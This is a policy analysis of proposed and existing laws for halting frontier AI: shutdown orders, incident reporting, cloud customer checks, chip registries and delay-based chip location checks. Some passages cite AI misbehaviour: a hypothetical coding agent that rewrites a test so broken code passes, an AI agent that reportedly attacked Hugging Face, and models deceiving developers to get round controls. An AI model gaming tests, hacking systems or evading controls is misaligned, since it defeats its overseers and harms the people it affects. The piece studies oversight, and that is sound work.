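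The list does not include stopping a training run. The power is for emergency shutdowns, used against one company at a time and after something has gone wrong. The text also does not explain what the developer of an open-weight model should do about copies other people have already downloaded.

To order a stop, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The bill sets no deadline in hours for compliance, so each order would have to set its own. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. The Secretary must also report to Congress, with no fixed deadline. Separately, companies must report incidents within 15 days.

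The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, and must obey it in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The order has no expiry date.

**Penalties.** The fine for defying an emergency order is up to $20 million a day, and for other violations up to $2 million a day, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. A company that earns the minimum $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would soon ruin it. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day and could afford the fine. The department can also ask the Attorney General to sue, which may worry a large company more, because defying an injunction is contempt of court.

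One clause could undermine these penalties. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the law treats the violation as never having happened. This is reasonable for a faulty reporting system, but the clause makes no exception for emergency orders. A company whose off switch failed during an emergency might therefore avoid any fine by repairing it within 30 days.

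At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Other bills, and the European power

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains a broader power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the power covers training runs as well as finished models. The Secretary could act before any harm occurred if a model posed a present or impending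 risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside inspectors. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an inspector who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

A first order, on preliminary evidence, would last 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. These limits suit an emergency but would make a long halt laborious. To keep one developer's model suspended for two years, the Secretary would need the first order, a final order and seven renewals. The Secretary would have to repeat this process for every other developer.

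Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act's timetable, this power took effect in August 2026. It covers only the European market, so the Commission could keep an American model away from European customers but couldn't stop a company from training it in Texas.

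| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | European Commission |
| When | After a covered incident | When a catastrophe is present or impending | When necessary and appropriate to enforce the Act |
| Can it stop training? | Not listed | Yes | No |
| How long an order lasts | No limit | 45 days, then 90, renewable | No fixed limit |
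| Who hears an appeal | The same Secretary, then an appeals court | An administrative hearing, then a district court | EU courts |
| Largest fine | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, plus criminal penalties if wilful | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. Daily fines under the AI Kill Switch Act would add up to that amount after 75 days.

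The two American bills could conflict if Congress passed both. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency order the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer might then argue that Homeland Security had lost its power in the most serious cases, and Congress would have to say which department was in charge. Trahan has since revised the proposal to leave stronger state laws in force. Her office published an outline on 19 November, but no new bill text had followed by the end of the month.

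Two other proposals would have the government act earlier. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so officials could stop a release by withholding approval. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

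Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further, with a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Under the bill, Congress would order the halt itself instead of leaving the decision to an official. The idea has some public support. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which half of American adults said development should be paused.

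In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models costing over $100 million to be able to shut those models down completely, including during training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

### Objections and safeguards

Klaassen and Frazier argue in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switches, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act does specify who would use them. It is vaguer about what an order would shut off, because "such technology" could mean one version of a model, every version, or every product that other companies have built on it.

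It is vaguest about when an official could order a stop. Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a program but instead rewrites the test so that the broken program passes. The agent has arguably pursued a goal its developer did not intend, which would be enough for a loss-of-control scenario. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes the emergency shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when instruments detect hazardous conditions. An engineer can set such a system to act at a particular pressure or temperature, but no instrument measures an AI system's goals, so an official would have to judge them from its behaviour.

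The drafters' main answer is proportionality. Lieu's office says the government's response would match the severity of the incident, so the coding agent might lead only to a suspended account. This does limit the power, because a court could overturn an excessive order. But the text lets CISA revise only the definitions of covered companies and systems, not the list of incidents, so CISA couldn't add a minimum level of harm by rule. Congress could add one, such as the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, which would rule out trivial cases. That bill also covers impending risks, so officials would not have to wait for the harm to occur.

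R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also warns that officials might treat every reported flaw as grounds to shut down a model, even though all software has flaws that need patching. Anthropic made much the same complaint in June, saying that applying the government's standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the July incident is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

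The fear of political abuse has more evidence behind it. In February and March 2026, before the export order, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use its models. They told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Federal judge Rita Lin struck down these measures in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported Lin's finding that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, and her warning that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate".

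None of this proves that the June order was also retaliation. The two cases had different legal grounds, and Rozenshtein considers the basis for the export order at least plausible. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The letter gave no reasons that anyone could check, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the order was made in good faith.

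The AI Kill Switch Act offers modest protection against such abuse. The president can dismiss all three officials involved, so consultation between them is a weak check on a president with a grudge. The report to Congress would help more if it had a deadline. The FRONTIER Act has stronger safeguards. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, the Secretary must justify it at a hearing, and the order expires unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The Act's exclusivity clause would also make it harder to use export law to get round these rules, although an administration could still claim to be acting on another ground, such as foreign espionage.

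Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested outside assessment as another safeguard. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, published shortly before the June order, he supported a government power to block a model that posed unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against political favouritism. An outside assessment would make it harder to defend an order made on a pretext, but it would take time, so a law might let an official act first and require the assessment before the order could be renewed.

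Critics of the June order also objected to its lack of due process. The Cato Institute (2026) argued that it broke basic principles of the rule of law, including that people should be able to know the rules in advance. An article in War on the Rocks argued similarly that even if the government's technical case was sound, the government needed a structured way to test the evidence and choose a proportionate remedy. Lieu says the bill would fix this by giving the government "clear authority and process". Anthropic, which was subject to the June order, also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

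The hardest question about that process is whether an appeal should suspend the order. If it did, a company could keep a dangerous system running just by filing a petition. Lieu and Moran therefore make the company obey first, and it would know the result of its petition within seven days of the order. A court could take much longer. The Pentagon case took six months to reach a final ruling in the district court, and the AI Kill Switch Act gives judges no deadline. Nothing in the bill prevents them from suspending a shutdown order while they consider it, but they might hesitate if the government was warning of a catastrophe. An expiry date like the FRONTIER Act's would limit the damage from a mistaken order even if the courts were slow.

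Shutdowns also hurt people who depend on the models. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argued that the June order, which was meant to prevent cyberattacks, hurt cyber defenders. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers saw the order as a reason for Europe to build its own AI. The harm to users will grow as hospitals, banks and utilities hand more work to AI agents.

The drafters tried to allow for this. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require a way of moving essential operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But neither is a condition that an emergency order has to meet. Companies can make some preparations themselves, and TechTarget advises technology managers to cover AI shutdowns in their contracts with suppliers. A stronger law could require developers of widely used models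 to keep an older version ready, and require the Secretary to explain any order that also shut down the older version.

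## Making developers and cloud companies report

An official with the power to stop an AI system still has to find it. If a model starts attacking hospitals, the official must know who controls it, which data centres run copies of it, who owns those data centres, and whom to contact at any hour. To enforce a halt, the official must also know which training runs are in progress or about to start. Nobody could collect all this during an emergency, so the law has to make companies report it beforehand.

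### A model reporting form

Neither the European Union nor any American state yet collects all of this information. A form to collect it all might have seven parts, all sent to one national office. "Operator" here means the company that runs the data centre.

| What to report | Who reports | When | Who in the office receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name, parent company and main owners | Developer and operator | On registration, then within a week of any change | Registration staff |
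| Three people able to carry out a shutdown, at least one always on call | Developer and operator | On registration, then within a day of any change | Duty desk |
| Each data centre's address, power supply, and number and type of AI chips | Operator | Every three months, and before any large expansion | Inspectors |
| Planned training: expected FLOP, chips, sites and dates | Developer | 30 days before the start | Inspectors |
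| Training in progress: FLOP so far and any change of site | Developer | Weekly | Inspectors |
| Finished models: the sites that may run them or store their weights | Developer | Before adding a site | Duty desk |
| Incidents | Developer and operator | By phone within hours, in writing within 72 hours | Duty desk |

Developers and operators should file separate reports because they know different things. A developer that rents its chips knows which model it is training, and its cloud company knows which building the chips are in. Officials can also compare the two reports and ask about any differences.

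Developers need to give advance notice of training runs because a whole run can start and finish between periodic reports. A site as large as Colossus 2 could in principle complete about 45 two-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each between quarterly reports.

The form would create a security risk, because a list of every place that stores a frontier model's weights would be valuable to spies and thieves. The office would need security at least as good as the developers', and it could limit the damage from a leak by keeping the list of sites separate from the other reports.

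### The duties in force

Three laws show how far governments have got. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the other two already apply.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for the fuller duties | Over $500 million a year for the fuller duties |
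| Notice of a new model | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that it will | Public report by the time of release | Public report by the time of release |
| Registration of developers | No separate register | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
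| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The EU gives officials the earliest warning. Article 52 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives a developer two weeks to notify them once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training begins. But 29,000 H100s can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in ten days, so a notice sent on the last permitted day could arrive after the run had ended. The notice also doesn't have to include the chips' location, only evidence that the model meets the threshold.

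The EU's duty to notify took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, EUbusiness notes. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". Signatories promise a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

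California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to report incidents and to send the state a summary, every three months, of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. This matters for a halt because a developer may use its most capable model for months without selling it.

The incident reports have proved less useful. The state said the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face in July did not meet the threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition helps explain why. It covers four kinds of incident:

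- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe

The fourth kind does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. An agent can therefore break into another company's computers without triggering a report, if nobody gets hurt. An authority needs to hear about such near misses to have time to act.

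OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends SB 53's general approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the state checks their claims, but says California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

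New York comes closest to establishing whom to call. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose final version Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until they file a disclosure statement that names their owners and a first, second and third contact. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November and that the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law a week later.

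These contacts have to answer officials' inquiries, but the Act doesn't require them to be available at night or able to shut anything down. It also doesn't require the addresses of data centres outside the company's own offices. But the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could probably add data centres and chip counts to the form without a new law. It is less clear whether the office has the staff to use this information, since it made its first full-time hire only in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

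New York's 72-hour deadline is much better suited to an emergency than California's 15 days. But New York defines an incident almost the same way, so its law probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face attack either.

### The federal rule that lapsed

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty closer to what a halt requires. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, along with their security measures and safety-test results. It also told owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power.

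Owners had to report a cluster if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, a cluster that size would finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 29 days. A cluster less than a third as large could finish the same run in 100 days and would not have to be reported. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) said the threshold would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models but would still identify the main companies.

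The Commerce Department proposed two rules to carry out the order. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify their customers' identities and report foreigners who trained very large models. In September 2024 it proposed that developers and cluster owners report every quarter, including their plans for the next six months. These reports would have given officials a list of planned training runs, which no current American law provides.

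Critics objected that Biden had used the Defense Production Act to demand information instead of goods. The department had finalised neither proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later Trump signed a new order, which the law firm Alston & Bird says directs agencies to eliminate regulatory barriers to AI. Congress has not passed a law to replace Biden's order. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the administration wants a single federal law instead of a patchwork of state ones.

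For now, a federal official looking for a developer's emergency contacts might have to ask New York, which publishes the names of registered developers but not their contact details. California can pass incident reports to the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but only if a developer has filed one. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

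### How cloud companies can check their customers

Banks have to find out who their customers are and report suspicious payments. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out AI chips. A scheme of this kind has four steps:

1. Before renting out a large number of chips, the cloud company verifies the customer's legal identity, its real owners and the source of its money.
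2. The company adds up the chip-hours used by every account that the customer controls, including accounts bought through resellers.
3. It flags any customer whose total could be enough for a training run above the threshold.
4. It reports the customer, the number of chips and their location to the authority, ideally before the run begins.

The third step requires converting FLOP into chip-hours, because cloud companies bill by the hour. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $170 million at $2.50 an hour. But a customer using 8-bit arithmetic at the chip's full rated speed would need only 14 million chip-hours. No real run is that efficient, so a cloud company that flagged every customer who used 14 million chip-hours would catch every run above the threshold that used only its own H100s. It would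 also flag customers who were only running chatbots, and would need workload verification (checking what kind of computation the chips are doing) to distinguish them from customers training models.

Developers could escape this scheme in several ways, such as splitting an order among cloud companies. If a developer divided 69 million chip-hours equally among six companies, each would see less than 12 million and none would flag the order. The authority could respond by collecting reports at a much lower level, such as one million chip-hours, and adding them up itself. To stay below that level, the developer would need about 70 suppliers and would have to get chips in dozens of data centres to work together. The drawback is that the government would have a record of any customer who spent $2.5 million renting chips.

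A developer could also rent through shell companies. Checks on ownership and payment would catch careless developers, but a foreign government can set up companies with real offices and separate bank accounts. Technical records may reveal more, because chips training one model have to exchange large amounts of data. Heavy traffic between two supposedly unrelated customers would therefore be a reason to investigate.

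Neither method helps with a developer that owns its chips, because it has no cloud company to report it. This is a large gap, since Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all train models in their own data centres. The 2023 proposal left open the possibility of covering in-house computing above the threshold, with the owner keeping the same records as a cloud company. A dishonest owner would not keep them, so the authority would have to rely on a chip registry, which would record each chip's buyer.

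### Hadfield's proposal: no registration, no sale

All these duties depend on companies choosing to report or officials catching those that don't. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, proposed giving the companies' customers a reason to check as well. She developed the idea with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, and the publisher Tim O'Reilly.

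In *Building an Off Switch for AI*, Hadfield (2023) proposes that a government set up a national registry and require developers to disclose facts about their models to it in confidence, including size, training data, computing power, known capabilities, safety-test results and safeguards. The requirement might initially apply to models at or above the level of GPT-4. It would be illegal to sell, give away or buy an unregistered model or its services.

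The ban on buying gives buyers some of the work of enforcement. Hadfield compares it to the rule that employers must check that a new worker has permission to work. The government doesn't have to visit every workplace, because companies' lawyers and personnel departments do the checking to avoid a penalty. Likewise, a hospital or bank would look up a model in the registry before signing a contract.

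If officials discovered a serious fault in a registered model, they could then deregister it, and every law-abiding customer would have to stop using it. Developers would also find it harder to raise money for models they might not be able to sell. Over time, officials could add conditions for registration, such as passing certain tests, which would turn the registry into a licensing system. Countries could apply the same rule to imports, which would put pressure on foreign developers that wanted to sell there.

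Hadfield expects some people to cheat and black markets to appear. The ban applies only to the market, which is a more serious weakness for a halt. A developer could keep training a deregistered model, or use it internally for AI research, without selling anything. Investors might eventually withdraw, but that would take months, and a government with its own AI programme might not need investors. Deregistration also wouldn't remove downloaded copies of an open-weight model, although it would make businesses reluctant to use them. The proposal would therefore be more useful for slowing AI development or withdrawing a faulty product than for stopping a training run.

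New York's law is stricter in one respect, since an unregistered large developer may not even develop a frontier model in the state. But it registers companies instead of models, and customers have no duty to check. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists the penalty as $1,000 for each day without a filing, or $365,000 a year, which is tiny for a company that by definition earns more than $500 million.

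Registering models would not show officials who had deployed a particular AI agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach to register agents in tiers. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier, and standard registration would also record its purpose, the data it may use and the person responsible for it. Companies that registered would get some legal protection. If a rogue agent's registration named the person responsible, an official could call that person to stop it without shutting down the model for everyone else.

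### Catching false reports

A company that plans to break a halt will not report its plans, and fines are unlikely to deter it. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to report an incident or for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every half hour. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which protects honest mistakes but also lets a dishonest company argue that its misleading statements qualify.

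Outsiders can catch some failures. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could spot the gap because the assessments were supposed to be public. It could not have checked the confidential summaries that developers send to the state.

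Auditors could do that job. A 2026 Illinois law requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act, but StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported in November on a proposed second version that would use state-licensed auditors and might limit developers' computing power. Audits of safety practices would not necessarily reveal a hidden cluster. To look for one, auditors would need to compare a company's chip purchases and cloud bills with the equipment in its data centres.

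Employees may notice a hidden project before any auditor does. A large training run involves researchers, network engineers, buyers and building staff, and any of them could report it. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for raising concerns about catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed this group. The Act now covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, which leaves out an engineer who notices 30,000 undeclared chips. California's general employment law might still protect that engineer, because it covers people who report illegal acts. New York's final Act omits whistleblower protections altogether, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

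A stronger whistleblower rule for a halt would cover all staff and contractors, let them report directly to the authority, and pay them for doing so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so a 30% reward would be $300,000, which may not persuade an employee whose shares are worth millions. Larger fines would increase the reward and also help deter the company.

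Officials can also check reports against physical evidence. Electricity is the easiest to measure, because utilities already meter it, but it gives only a rough count of chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 uses about 845 watts for computing per H100-equivalent and New Carlisle about 1,270, because the sites contain different chips. A site drawing 100 MW for computing could therefore hold between 79,000 and 118,000 H100-equivalents. The difference of 39,000 is more than enough to hide a cluster that could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days.

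Sales records could show the type of chip, which would narrow that range a good deal. Officials could also compare the total number of declared chips with the number sold. But at the end of 2025, 4 to 8 million of the H100-equivalents sold were not yet running, and a hidden cluster of 29,000 would be less than 1% of that number. To find such a cluster, officials would have to track individual chips from the factory to the data centre.

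## Counting AI chips and checking where they are

A chip registry lists every AI chip, its owner and its declared location, like government registers of cars and aircraft. Somebody would have to account for every chip that left the factory, so officials could notice 29,000 missing chips that no data-centre report mentions.

### What a registry records

The record starts at the factory, where each chip gets a serial number, but a printed number is easy to fake. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says smugglers usually use a shell company to import the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them to China.

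The registry therefore needs an identifier that is harder to copy. Modern AI chips hold a secret key, a long number that the chip uses to sign messages. A matching public key lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. If the registry stores the public key next to the serial number, an inspector can have a chip sign a message and check whether the chip matches its label.

After that, the registry needs a new entry whenever a chip changes hands, moves or stops working.

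| Event | Who reports it | What the registry records | How officials can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Designer and packaging plant | Serial number, model, public key | Compare with deliveries of memory to the plant |
| Assembly | Server maker | Which chips are in which server | Compare with the designer's shipments |
| Sale or lease | Seller and buyer, separately | New owner and delivery address | Look for sales that only one side reports |
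| Installation or move | Owner | Data centre and date | Location check or visit |
| Retirement | Owner | Date and reason | Require the owner to return or destroy the chip |
| Loss or theft | Owner | Date and last known place | Investigate |

The memory check works because each chip needs a fixed amount of high-bandwidth memory. An H100 uses five stacks, so a plant that received a million stacks should have produced nearly 200,000 H100s, allowing for some waste. If it declared only 150,000, officials would ask where the rest went.

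The record has to begin at manufacture because some chips are never sold. Google, for example, installs many of its TPUs in its own data centres. In an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that other chips pass through several companies before they reach their users, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. If the buyer and seller report each sale separately, a smuggler needs an accomplice or a shell company on the other side.

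Retirement is easy to abuse, because an owner can declare a working chip broken and move it elsewhere. If a company with 3 million chips overstated its yearly failure rate by one percentage point, it would gain 30,000 unregistered chips, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days. Requiring owners to hand in failed chips would prevent most of this abuse.

### Chips already sold

A registry that covered only new chips would miss the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and everything sold since. To inventory these chips, officials could start with the designers' sales records and ask each buyer to confirm that it still has the chips or name the next owner. They would ask each later owner the same question until they reached the current user.

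Most of the stock would be quick to trace. The five largest owners held 71% of it at the end of 2025, so their declarations alone would cover about 14 million H100-equivalents. The remaining 6 million or so would take much longer because they belong to many owners in many countries, and some passed through resellers that have since closed. An amnesty could persuade owners with poor paperwork to come forward. After a deadline, designers could refuse repairs and software updates for undeclared chips, which would make them less valuable but would not stop them working.

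### Who keeps the registry, and how auditors test it

Chip designers already know their chips' serial numbers and first buyers, so they could start a registry soonest. But they would be policing their own customers, and a government would still have to combine the records of Nvidia, Google, AMD and others. A national agency can legally require every company in the supply chain to provide information. Under a treaty, each country might want an international body to hold the records, or at least check them, since no government would rely on a rival's list.

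In the United States, the obvious agency for this work is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), BIS is short of money and uses outdated technology, even though the administration has requested $450 million for it for fiscal year 2027. Avellar suggests that BIS accredit private auditors to do much of the checking. No such accreditation system exists yet, but if one did, it would be better for BIS to choose each company's auditor, because an auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

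Auditors don't have to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips at a site but has moved 100 of them, or 1%, elsewhere. An auditor who picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. The auditor has to pick the numbers, and each chip should sign a fresh message on the spot so that the company can't present another chip in its place.

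The same method is less helpful for a whole country or the world. If 29,000 of 20 million registered chips have gone to a secret cluster, a random sample of 2,100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and on average would include three. But if clerks have recorded the wrong place for 1% of all chips, the sample will also include about 21 innocent errors. Investigators would have to follow up all 24 cases to find the three that matter. The registry therefore depends on accurate records, and keeping them will be laborious. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that manufacturers used to send employees to watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination, but that this is expensive and open to abuse, and that it is hard to account for millions of chips that way.

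### How many chips smugglers move

American export controls give the best evidence of how chips escape supervision. Since 2022 the United States has barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have repeatedly got round the ban. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, equal to one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026. If they were all H100s, a developer who controlled all of them could do 15 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, each lasting 100 days.

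That estimate is very uncertain. Indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers then use statistical models to estimate the amount of undetected smuggling. Feldgoise points out that it matters a great deal whether the undetected share is 50% or 90% of the total. At 50%, the true figure is twice the detected amount, and at 90% it is ten times as much.

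C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced three routes using Chinese government records, trade data and company registers. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, its report on the findings, describes them:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts that went through companies without proper credentials.
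- Traders sent 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was reportedly Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, brought in $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025. Its complicated ownership may include people with ties to China.

The Megaspeed finding concerns who owns the company and does not prove that its chips went to China. The purchases and shipments on the other two routes total about $15 million, enough to buy about 440 H100s at their launch price, or roughly a thousandth of the estimate of 450,000. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the problem, because they count only chips the documents explicitly mention. Single deals can be far larger. Grunewald says some shipments contain 10,000 chips and go straight into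 a data centre. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

A registry would have listed each of these chips with a plausible owner and a lawful address. To find out that the addresses were false, officials would have needed a way to check where the chips were.

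### How a chip can prove where it is

The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Engineers call it ping-based or delay-based location verification. It works like this:

1. Officials or a trusted company set up a "landmark" server at a known place, preferably near the data centre where the chip should be.
2. The server sends the chip a challenge, a long random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a timer.
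3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the timer and uses the public key in the registry to check that the right chip signed the right number.
5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance is:

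distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. In practice it is probably much nearer, because cables rarely run straight and the network equipment and the signing take time.

Suppose a company says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur but has moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. A signal through fibre would take at least 25 milliseconds to travel from a server in Kuala Lumpur to the chip and back. If the rule requires an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip fails the check however good its internet connection is.

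The owner can delay the chip's reply, but this only makes the chip look further away. To look nearer than it is, the chip would have to reply before the challenge arrived, and it can't sign a number it hasn't received. Network congestion can also delay replies, but the server can send many challenges and keep the fastest reply, since one quick reply is enough to show that the chip is close.

The method can't give a chip's address, and it works badly near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need an answer from a chip in under 2 milliseconds to show that the chip had not crossed the border. For chips near the border, officials would need to put servers very close to the data centres or send inspectors.

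GPS would be more precise, but Transformer notes that its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged delay-based checks the most promising option and recommended combining them with a central chip registry. It estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A worldwide network of dedicated landmarks would cost more. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that this would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is about the price of 370 H100s. A demonstration with H100s used ordinary cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that officials could rent much of the network.

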